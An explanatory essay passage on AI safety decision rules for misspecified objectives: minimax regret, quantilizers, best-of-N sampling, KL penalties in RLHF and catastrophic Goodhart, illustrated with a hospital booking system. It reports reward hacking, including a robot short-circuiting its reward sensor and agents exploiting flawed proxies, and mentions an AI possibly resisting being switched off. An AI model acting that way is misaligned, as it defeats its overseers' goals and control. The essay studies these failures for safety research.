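Developers often train language models against a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a response. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask which worst-case rule suits this setting. They assume that for each prompt, the errors in the predicted rewards of all possible responses add up to at most δ. The language model picks response i with probability πᵢ, and its predicted reward is r̂ᵢ. Its greatest regret is

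δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σⱼ πⱼr̂ⱼ.

The maximum selects responses that the model rarely gives but that have a high predicted reward, because neglecting them would produce the most regret.

Suppose three responses have predicted rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 4. Maximizing the worst-case value divides the probability equally between the top two responses, even though one has a higher predicted reward. Minimizing the worst-case regret gives them probabilities of 62.5 and 37.5 percent. As δ approaches 0, the regret rule puts all the probability on the response with the highest predicted reward. As δ grows, the rule approaches equal probability for every response, including the worst ones.

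Wang and colleagues measured success with a separate "gold" reward that stood in for true quality. The best score during training was 1.43 for their regret method, 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms with no worst-case protection, and 0.79 for the method that maximized worst-case value. The last method's low score in this test fits the complaint that maximin is too cautious, although the gold reward is only a stand-in for human judgment.

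Other recent work defines the set differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) plans for the worst reward function among those that correlate with the proxy. It reports better worst-case performance and more stable results than earlier methods. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) allows for errors in the source of the preference data, which may be a group of people or another model. Both methods require someone to decide how wrong the proxy could be.

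### Averaging and asking

A Bayesian agent would average over the candidate objectives and ask its designers for clarification when the answer would be useful enough to justify the effort. Averaging alone does not make the agent especially cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing the average over a set of reward functions is the same as maximizing a single function, their mean. The agent pursues that mean as hard as any other objective, so most of its extra safety has to come from what it learns.

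The value of asking about the objective depends heavily on the prior. With weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, plan A has an expected value of 89.2 points. If the booking system could learn the true objective before choosing, the expected value would rise to 0.90 × 100 + 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 45 = 95.7, so asking is worth up to 6.5 points. With weights of 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002, asking is worth at most 0.65 points. An agent that is overconfident about its objective is therefore more likely to choose badly and less likely to ask.

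This sharpens Abram Demski's objection in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* that averaging only moves the problem to the prior. He thinks an agent with a badly chosen prior over utility functions is about as likely to over-optimize the wrong thing as one with a single wrong function. The criticism is fair for an agent whose prior makes asking seem pointless, but perhaps too harsh for one that can ask, since a single rejection of plan A changed the booking system's choice.

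Minimax regret can be used to value asking which objective is true, without a prior. The answer would lower the hospital's greatest regret to 0, so asking is worth 30 points, or almost 30 if the hospital can randomize. Under maximin, asking is worth nothing, because plan C already guarantees 45, and the hospital could get no more than that if it learned that U3 is true. Savage's complaint that maximin makes evidence worthless therefore applies to evidence about the objective too.

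### When the candidates include opposites

Worst-case rules give little guidance when the set of utility functions is very wide. Suppose the hospital's candidates also include −U1, under which seeing fewer patients is better.

| Plan | Score under −U1 | Lowest score | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aggressive | −100 | −200 | 245 |
| B, moderate | −70 | −70 | 70 |
| C, current practice | −50 | −50 | 50 |
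| N, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin now selects doing nothing, and minimax regret selects C instead of B. Any plan's scores under U1 and −U1 add up to 0, so its worst score can't be above 0. Its regrets under the two functions add up to 100, so its greatest regret is at least 50.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a general version of this result. He measures the share of attainable value that a policy π loses under a reward function R,

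(best value − value of π) / (best value − worst value),

which he calls proportional regret. It doesn't depend on the zero point or the unit of R. If the candidates include both R and some −mR + b with m above 0, every policy has a proportional regret of at least one half under one of them, provided that the agent's choices make any difference to R. The reason is that the policy's proportional regrets under R and its opposite add up to 1, so they can't both be below one half.

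In Turner's example, an agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. One candidate reward function rewards time in the first state, and the other rewards time in the second. In the long run, an agent that alternates gets half of the attainable reward under each, and no policy can guarantee more. A set of reward functions that allows each state's reward to take any value in a fixed range always contains opposed pairs like this one.

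The theorem assumes that the agent never finds out which candidate is true. If a supervisor can give it the right policy after t steps, and it can always return to its starting point within k steps, Turner bounds the proportional regret by 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ is the per-step discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and t and k both equal to 10, the bound is about 0.18. Correction may not help if the agent has to make an irreversible choice before then.

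In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion for an agent that does receive rewards but can't trust them. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The agent knows neither the true reward function nor how errors distort it. If every combination of the two is possible, any policy's greatest regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

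The proof pairs each possible world with another in which every state with a true reward of x has a true reward of 1 − x instead. The errors also differ, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. The agent therefore behaves identically in them, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so it can't do well in both. The robot, for instance, can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking a cake.

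Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most two states have false rewards, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common. Even then, in a case they construct with n states open to error, a Bayesian agent that tries to maximize the true reward can lose 1 − 1/n per step out of a possible 1 (0.99 when n = 100). After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks most promising under its prior, but that state is nearly worthless in some world with the same observations. This loss occurs in the worst world in the set, so it is consistent with the agent doing best on average under its own prior. Treating observed rewards only as evidence of the true reward therefore gives no guarantee against systematic errors.

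They show that an agent can overcome this problem if it gets feedback about states other than the one it is in. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them distorts what the agent observes, and rewards are either 0 or 1. If the agent can observe only the reward of its current state, and it sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, three combinations of true rewards remain possible. If it can observe both rewards from both states, and the observations agree, only one combination remains. More generally, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than twice as many states as could distort its observations. They also show that choosing at random among highly rewarded states can help when false rewards are rare.

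The impossibility theorems apply only when the set contains both a candidate utility function and its negation. The hospital can easily rule out −U1, since no hospital aims to see fewer patients. A robust rule therefore still depends on someone knowing which objectives to exclude, and it fails if an excluded objective turns out to be the true one.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

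Minimax regret has had some experimental success against goal misgeneralization, an error that resembles a wrong objective. An agent trained on one goal learns to pursue another because the same behavior achieved both in most of its training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives the example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse's true goal is to reach a piece of cheese, but the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

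They call a maze "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can do badly on the true one. Let α be the share of such mazes in training and β their share afterwards. In each of them, some optimal policy for the proxy loses more than C of the true reward, which lies between 0 and 1. They assume that training finds a policy within ε of the best, and prove two theorems:

1. If training maximizes expected reward and α is at most ε, it may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after training and loses more than βC of the true reward.
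2. If training minimizes the greatest expected regret, the policy it finds loses at most ε of the true reward, whatever the mix of mazes after training.

For example, let α be 0.01, ε 0.02, β 0.9 and C 0.8. On average, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within ε of optimal, but more than 0.72 afterwards. Under minimax regret, an adversary would train the mouse on mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, which would make its failure obvious. Because the mouse can see which maze it is in, some policy is optimal in every maze and has zero regret. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of that minimum can't lose more than ε in any maze.

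Maximin doesn't give the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can allow goal misgeneralization if the best possible reward is low in some mazes. In a maze where the mouse can't reach the cheese, every policy scores zero, so an adversary looking for low scores may keep choosing that maze, and the mouse learns nothing from it.

The experiments compared ordinary training on random mazes with two methods that approximate minimax regret. One method stores mazes where the agent's estimated regret is high and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes small changes to the stored mazes. The tasks were the corner task, one where the cheese usually lay on a dish, and one where the mouse had to collect keys and open chests.

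With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless about 10 percent of the training mazes distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough. With either regret-based method, the mouse learned the right goal in the corner task at 1 percent. The method that changes mazes remained reliable in all three tasks with as little as 0.001 percent, if it could calculate the exact regret.

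Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each maze. The methods were less reliable when they had to estimate it from the agent's best result so far. In the key task, where high rewards in distinguishing mazes were hard to reach by chance, the method that changes mazes did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also needs access to distinguishing mazes. If training contained none, the maze-changing method worked only when its changes could create them.

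Both theorems assume that the reward in training is correct wherever the proxy and the true goal diverge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those cases. As in Savage's original use of the rule, the utility function in their problem is known, and the uncertainty is about which maze the agent will face.

Their result therefore covers an agent that learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the hospital trains its booking system with U3, which counts missed urgent cases, but urgent cases are rare in the training data. The system may learn to pursue the number of patients seen, and minimax regret could correct this by finding weeks with many urgent cases. If the hospital mistakenly trains the system with U1, the adversary will look for weeks in which it could have seen more patients, and training on those weeks would make it better at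 pursuing the wrong objective.

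## Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better actions

Worst-case rules can protect the hospital against missed urgent cases only if someone has included U3, or something close to it, in the set of rival objectives. A quantilizer needs no such set. It uses a reference policy, a trusted way of acting such as current human practice, and limits how much more often it takes any action than that policy would.

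Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the rule in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing and the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

### Drawing from the top of the reference distribution

Let γ(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and let q be a number above 0 and at most 1. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top fraction q of the reference distribution, and draws at random from that part. Each action above the cutoff gets the probability

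P(a) = γ(a)/q.

Actions below the cutoff get zero probability, and the action at the cutoff gets whatever remains. With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-ranked action that the reference policy might take.

Suppose the hospital's human schedulers do nothing (N) in 25 percent of weeks, follow current practice (C) in 60 percent, the moderate plan (B) in 14 percent, and the aggressive plan (A) in 1 percent. A scores highest under U1 and B second highest, and together they make up 15 percent of the reference distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.15 therefore picks A with probability 0.01/0.15, or 6.7 percent, and B with probability 0.14/0.15, or 93.3 percent. The table gives the average score for several values of q.

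| q | Chance of plan A | U1 (proxy) | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1% | 40.8 | 38.8 | 27.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.3% | 54.4 | 51.7 | 37.1 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 56.6 | 52.6 | 33.1 |
| 0.15 | 6.7% | 72.0 | 58.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 76.0 | 56.0 | −24.0 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100 | 40 | −200 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.75 improves results under all three objectives, because it removes the weeks in which the schedulers do nothing. Below 0.75, every gain under U1 comes with a loss under U3. At q = 0.15, the quantilizer does far better under U3 than a maximizer, but worse than the schedulers themselves.

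### The bound on hidden costs

Let c(a) be a hidden cost of action a, meaning harm that the proxy leaves out. It can be any function that is never negative. No action's probability under the quantilizer exceeds γ(a)/q, so

Σₐ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σₐ γ(a)c(a).

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. If plan A does 200 points of hidden harm and the other plans do none, the schedulers cause an expected harm of 0.01 × 200 = 2. The quantilizer causes 2/0.15 = 13.3, and a maximizer causes 200.

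The proof doesn't depend on which action is harmful or why, so the bound holds equally for missed urgent cases, patients without smartphones, and problems nobody at the hospital has imagined. None of the rules that start from a list of candidate objectives can give a bound this general.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same bound achieves a higher proxy score. Suppose a rule gives some action a\* a probability above γ(a\*)/q. Let the hidden cost be 1/γ(a\*) for that action and zero for all others. The expected cost is then 1 under the reference policy and more than 1/q under the rule, which breaks the bound. Any rule that satisfies the bound for every possible cost must therefore keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. The quantilizer gets the highest proxy score within these caps because it fills the best action up to its cap, then the next best, until the probabilities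 add up to 1.

Choosing plan B every week narrowly fails this test for q = 0.15, because it multiplies B's probability by 1/0.14 = 7.1 and the limit is 6.7. Choosing C every week multiplies C's probability by only 1.67. A quantilizer with the same factor has q = 0.6 and scores 55.5 under U1, compared with 50 for C.

The theorem also counts against a common way of combining imitation with optimization, in which the agent picks the single action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behavior. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that when actions form a continuum, the reference policy takes each exact action with probability zero. There is therefore no limit on the hidden harm from an agent that always picks one such action.

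### How to choose q

Carey writes the true objective as U + I, where U is the proxy and I is everything it leaves out. He assumes that the average of I under the reference policy is at least −k, on the reasoning that a good teacher may forget to mention something but will usually still do it. If I is never positive, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

E[U] − k/q,

where E[U] is its expected proxy score.

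If U3 is the true objective, the amounts by which U1 overstates plans A, B and C give k = 0.01 × 300 + 0.14 × 50 + 0.60 × 5 = 13. The guarantee is then highest at q = 0.75, where it equals 37.1. With k = 1, it is highest at q = 0.15, where it equals 65.3. The hospital should use q = 0.15 if k is between 0.3 and 3.3, and q = 0.75 if k is between 3.3 and 40.8.

The hospital therefore has to estimate one number about behavior it has already seen. It could audit past weeks to estimate how much harm the patient count didn't reflect. This is an advantage over distributionally robust optimization applied to rival objectives, where no data can set the radius. But the auditors have to notice the harm, and the most harmful plan may not appear in the records. If the schedulers use plan A in 1 percent of weeks, there is a 59 percent chance that a full year of records doesn't include it.

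### Hidden benefits

The guarantee gets much weaker if the proxy also leaves out some good effects. If I can be as high as some positive number b, Carey's version of the bound becomes

E[U] − k/q − (1 − q)b/q.

With k = 1, b = 10 and q = 0.15, the hospital's guarantee falls from 65.3 to 8.7. To see why, suppose that plan A does 1,090 points of hidden harm and every other plan does 10 points of hidden good. These effects average −1 under the reference policy, so an audit that checked only the average would find little wrong. Under the quantilizer they average −63.3, because the harm becomes 6.7 times as likely and the expected benefit hardly changes.

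Taylor recognized a version of this problem. If ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, the reference policy may be acceptable only because these cancel out, and a quantilizer might select the actions with bad consequences without those with good ones.

Carey proves that quantilization loses its advantage under other assumptions. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the proxy or imitating the reference policy. If neither has a limit, only imitation has a guarantee. The case for quantilizing therefore depends on the proxy's errors being mostly overestimates. That assumption seems reasonable for a booking system that counts patients, but harder to defend for an agent whose actions have large and distant effects.

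### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, a simple method for improving a language model's answers, has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The developer draws N answers from the model, scores each with a proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer a can win only if it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N × γ(a). The expected hidden cost is therefore at most N times that of a single draw from the model.

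| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1/7 | 7.0% | 93.0% | 0% | 72.1 |
| Best of 7 | 6.8% | 61.1% | 32.1% | 65.6 |

Best-of-7 has a lower proxy score, as the optimality result requires, because sometimes all seven draws are poor. It has the practical advantage that nobody needs to know where the cutoff lies. (A pessimistic version also lowers each answer's score according to how uncertain it is.)

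*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the trade-off this creates between power and safety. If the model imitates a good person and the developer draws only one answer, the system is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. The bound applies equally to helpful and harmful plans. If the model would write a plan once in a billion attempts, choosing the best of 1,000 answers will produce that plan at most once in a million.

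The essay suggests asking the model to imitate an unusually capable person instead. This improves the answers without more sampling, but it changes the reference distribution, so the bound depends on how safe the model's imitation of that person is.

### Repeated choices

The factor 1/q applies to one choice. If the hospital quantilizes every week and the harm adds up from week to week, the yearly harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. But some harms depend on combinations of choices. Suppose staff can cope with one week of plan A but not with two in a row. In any two consecutive weeks, the schedulers choose A twice with probability 0.0001, while a quantilizer with q = 0.15 does so with probability 0.0044, 44 times as high. A harm that requires T particular choices can become (1/q)^T times as likely.

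The same problem affects actions that are safe only while they are rare. Suppose the schedulers send 1 percent of patients to a neighboring clinic, which can take up to three of every hundred. If the booking system raises the share to 6.7 percent, the chance of overloading the clinic rises from about 2 percent to 91 percent, a factor of 49. A single referral has no fixed hidden harm for the bound to multiply, because the harm depends on how many other patients are referred.

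The hospital could restore the bound by treating a whole year's schedule as one action and drawing from the top 15 percent of schedules. Any hidden harm from a schedule, including harm that depends on combinations, would then increase by a factor of at most 6.7. But the top 15 percent of schedules average only about 46 points a week under U1, compared with 72 for quantilizing each week separately, because the schedulers' weekly average over 52 weeks varies little from year to year.

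A less costly approach is available if the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for the situations the agent passes through. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, each action leads to a new state with known probabilities. Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy. If the average hidden penalty under the reference policy is at most k, the worst case places the whole penalty on the state whose share has grown most. The agent therefore maximizes

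average proxy reward − k × max over s of Z(s)/Z₀(s).

Suppose the schedulers leave the hospital overloaded 2 percent of the time, and a new policy raises this to 10 percent. If no other state's share grows by as large a factor, the ratio is 5, and with k = 2 the new policy loses 10 points. The schedulers' own ratio is 1, so they lose 2 points, and the new policy is better only if its average proxy reward is at least 8 points higher than theirs.

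The best policy under this rule may need to randomize, but it doesn't need to depend on earlier states if later rewards are discounted at a constant rate. Linear programming can find the guaranteed value in polynomial time. The method still misses harms that come from patterns over time, such as two aggressive weeks in a row, unless the state description includes those patterns.

The random choice that Everitt and colleagues studied for agents with false rewards is also a form of quantilization. Suppose there are n states, at most m of them give false rewards, and for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)n states truly have such a reward, so the chance of picking a falsely attractive one is at most m/((1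 − δ)n). With the best choice of δ, the agent's average loss per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(m/n))².

With 100 states, at most two of them false, the best δ is about 0.86 and the loss is at most 0.26 per step. Under similar assumptions, the Bayesian agent described earlier could lose 0.99 per step. These assumptions are generous, since an agent can rarely visit every state safely and then stay in the one it chooses.

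### Where a safe reference comes from

Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and ask where such a trusted heap would come from. The hospital took its probabilities from its schedulers' record. If it had no record and gave each of the four plans a probability of 25 percent, a quantilizer with q = 0.15 would choose plan A every time.

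The base distribution could also come from a predictive model of human behavior, but greater accuracy can be a drawback. A very accurate model of one scheduler in one situation may give nearly all the probability to a single plan, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model offers more variety, but some of that variety comes from the model's mistakes, and selecting by the proxy may favor those mistakes.

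The reference policy also determines whether the agent will hand its work over to a maximizer. An ordinary satisficer's decision rule permits building one, since a maximizer is very likely to meet the target. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the reference policy. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents. The objection looks strongest in software work, where people routinely write programs that search for the best solution.

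### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three modified video games and physics simulations, in each of which the agent received a flawed proxy.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | distance to the right at each step | reaching the goal quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | average forward lean | time upright plus distance traveled | more than 3,700 |
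| Video Pinball | game score | score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

To approximate a quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

The maximizer earned a high proxy reward and a low true reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers where it would bounce forever. The quantilizers did better than the maximizer every time.

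Imitation was much harder to beat. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations, but those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, because trapping the ball could only lower the true reward.

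Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while his networks only approximated one from a limited sample. The amount of data may explain part of the pattern. The top 1 percent of the Hopper demonstrations contains about 37 attempts, while the top 10 percent of the pinball games contains only 38, and pinball is much more complex. The experiments support the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximizing a bad proxy. They give less reason to choose it over plain imitation, which did best in two of the three tasks.

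### Aiming for a target

An agent can also avoid maximizing if its goal doesn't require it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that tries to bring the expected totals of one or more measures into a given range, called an aspiration set. A shopper's aspiration might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

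The agent needs a model of its environment. When there is only one measure, it first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach from each state. It then picks an action by any method and sets a target for the steps that follow. If that action would make the expected total too high or too low, the agent chooses at random between it and another action that errs in the opposite direction. After seeing the result, it adjusts the target for the next step.

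Suppose the booking system should see an average of 120 patients over two weeks. If it uses plan B in the first week, its target for the second is 50, which C meets exactly. If it starts with A, the remaining target is 20, which it can meet by choosing C with probability 0.4 and doing nothing otherwise. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets a feasible aspiration in expectation, and the computation grows linearly with the number of possible transitions.

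Meeting a target doesn't by itself prevent hidden harm. Three ways to average 60 patients in a single week show how much the choice of actions matters:

| Mixture | U1 | Standard deviation of U1 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B 50%, C 50% | 60 | 10 | 32.5 |
| A 20%, C 80% | 60 | 20 | −4 |
| A 60%, N 40% | 60 | 49 | −120 |

The agent therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the mixtures. Dima and colleagues suggest several, including low variance, closeness to a default policy, and avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. Low variance would select the first mixture here. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since a safety measure can also be a flawed proxy, and prefer choosing at random, with safer actions more likely. This design leaves more room for caution than maximizing does, but it lacks the quantilizer's bound on unforeseen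 harms.

### Whether the price is too high

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss satisficers and quantilizers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) as ways to limit how much an AI system optimizes. They argue that such limits restrict the agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where the proxy is fine, and they don't expect the added safety to justify those restrictions. They add that most methods of this kind remain untested in frontier systems and call for experiments to measure how much they reduce performance.

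Taylor's proposal partly answers this criticism, because she intended quantilizers for limited tasks. Some tasks need only a result that a skilled person would reach one time in a hundred, and q = 0.01 is enough for those. She also suggested "targeted-impact" quantilization, which keeps the agent's impact low in one specified domain but allows a large impact elsewhere. That would avoid a uniform restriction, but somebody would have to say in advance where the danger lies. The original bound was attractive because it didn't require this. The forum wiki entry *Quantilization* is closer to the critics' view, describing the quantilizer as mainly a theoretical tool and not a practical design.

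How much performance a quantilizer gives up also depends on the reference policy. A capable language model can be a much stronger reference than a human scheduler, and best-of-N sampling from it may then give up little. But the bound on harm is reassuring only if the reference is itself safe, and Shah and colleagues are concerned with systems whose ordinary behavior nobody can yet vouch for. High performance requires either a stronger reference, which is harder to trust, or a smaller q, which allows a larger multiple of the reference's own harm.

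Another possibility is to restrict optimization only once it starts doing damage, which Neth calls "chill optimization" in *Against Proxy Optimization*. People optimize the best proxy they have, stop as soon as true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to notice whether true utility is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it. Neth acknowledges that an AI system might not let people switch it off.

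The strategy works best when harm builds up gradually. Demski and Garrabrant warn that tightening a quantilizer can seem to improve its performance until it fails, possibly all at once. With q = 0.15, the booking system has an even chance of going ten weeks without choosing plan A. During those weeks, the hospital would have no disaster and would record 70 patients' worth of points, compared with the schedulers' 41.

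## Penalties for departing from a trusted policy

A quantilizer puts a hard cap on how much more often the agent takes an action than the reference policy does. A softer method lets the agent take any action but charges it for moving away from the reference policy. The agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

E_π[U] − λ × D(π, π₀),

where U is the proxy objective, π₀ is the reference policy, D is a divergence and λ is the price of moving away. Developers of language models use this objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The proxy there is a reward model, and π₀ is usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. The usual divergence is

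KL(π, π₀) = Σₐ π(a) × log(π(a)/π₀(a)),

which comes out in units called nats if the logarithm is natural.

With a KL penalty, the best policy chooses each action a with probability proportional to π₀(a) × exp(U(a)/λ). In the booking system example, π₀ is again the schedulers' record, in which plan A is rare.

| λ | Chance of plan A | U1 (proxy) | U3 | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (imitation) | 1% | 40.8 | 27.8 | 0 | 0 |
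| 100 | 1.8% | 46.4 | 28.9 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 2.9% | 51.0 | 27.7 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 10.8% | 61.3 | 9.1 | 0.45 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 47.6% | 80.4 | −79.8 | 1.90 | 22.5 |

A strong penalty allows a small improvement under both U1 and U3. As λ falls further, the system gains under U1 but loses heavily under U3, and the hospital can't tell from the U1 column when to stop lowering λ.

### A worst case over reward functions

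Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a penalty of this kind is a worst-case rule in disguise. Imagine an adversary who lowers the score of each action a by e(a), where a negative e(a) raises the score. For the KL penalty, the adversary may make any changes that satisfy

Σₐ π₀(a) × exp(e(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

The lowest value a policy can have after such changes is exactly E_π[U] − λ × KL(π, π₀), so an agent that maximizes this penalized objective is applying maximin to a set of reward functions.

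The adversary does the most damage by setting e(a) = λ × log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which lowers the scores of the actions the agent has made more common. In the row with λ = 20, this takes 47.7 points from plan A and 17.7 from B, and adds 2.3 to C and 52.3 to doing nothing. All four then score 52.3, so the agent has no reason to change its mix.

The choice of divergence therefore determines which errors the penalty guards against. U3 lies outside the KL set for every λ because it lowers the scores of A, B and C without raising any other score. Brekelmans and colleagues also find that a stronger penalty protects against a larger set of reward functions, correcting a suggestion in earlier work that the set might shrink.

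### What each divergence can bound

Let e now be the proxy's actual error, the proxy minus the true objective. A constant error doesn't affect any choice, so assume that e averages zero under the reference policy, and let σ be its standard deviation there. The average error under a new policy is

E_π[e] = Σₐ π₀(a) × (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1) × e(a).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The mean square of the middle factor is the chi-squared divergence,

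χ²(π, π₀) = Σₐ π₀(a) × (π(a)/π₀(a) − 1)²,

so E_π[e] ≤ σ × √χ².

If U3 is the true objective, U1's error has a standard deviation of 33.1 points under the schedulers' policy. At λ = 20, the bound allows the average error to grow by 33.1 × √1.47 ≈ 40.2 points, and it actually grows by 39.2. The bound requires no knowledge of which plans U1 overrates, only the typical size of the error in familiar behavior. (A quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is at most 1/q − 1, so the same bound covers it.)

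KL gives a bound only under a stricter condition. The adversary's constraint implies that, for every λ above 0,

E_π[e] ≤ λ × KL(π, π₀) + λ × log E_π₀[exp(e/λ)].

The last term is finite only if large positive errors are at least exponentially rare under the reference policy. If the error is normally distributed, the best λ bounds the average error by σ√(2 × KL), which is 2σ for a policy 2 nats from the reference. If the error has a power-law tail, the last term is infinite for every λ.

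### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty fails in such cases. To see how, suppose the reference policy produces an error of size t with probability t⁻³, and a new policy raises that probability to t^(−1/2) but otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

| Size of error, t | Probability under reference | Probability under new policy | Gain in proxy | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
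|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 100 | 0.22 | 10⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 10¹² |

As t grows, the proxy gain rises without limit while the KL penalty approaches zero. In the last row, the new policy makes the error 10¹⁵ times as likely. The KL penalty multiplies only the logarithm of that factor, about 34.5, by the 0.001 chance that the policy produces the error, whereas chi-squared uses the factor itself. The error's standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.001. Multiplying this by 10⁶, the square root of the chi-squared divergence, gives a bound of 1,000, which is exactly the error that occurs.

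Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for any heavy-tailed reward distribution, meaning one whose tail decays more slowly than any exponential. For any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference policy, some policy meets both. They prove this by raising the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, which adds about c to the average, and showing that the KL divergence this requires goes to zero as t grows. The result also holds for language models, where each token adds to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value has a light tail, these policies do no better on it than the reference policy, a failure that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

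The chi-squared bound is also useless if the error's tail is so heavy that its variance, and therefore σ, is infinite.

With light tails, a small KL divergence keeps the average reward close to the reference policy's. If the true value is also unbounded and independent of the error, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. But independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution, and that only options with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from these options, so selecting the highest scores yields a true value of at most about 1.

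Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed rewards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

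Sampling reveals little about extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling rated very highly. Producing the best one 1 percent of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence from the trusted policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. An agent would gain very little for that much divergence, unlike in the table above. The evidence favors light tails in these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed too.

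Even with heavy tails, only some high-scoring policies are catastrophic, and training might not find those. A bounded reward rules them out. But clipping a reward can introduce a new error, such as giving a stock-trading agent the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### When the reference policy is itself an imitation

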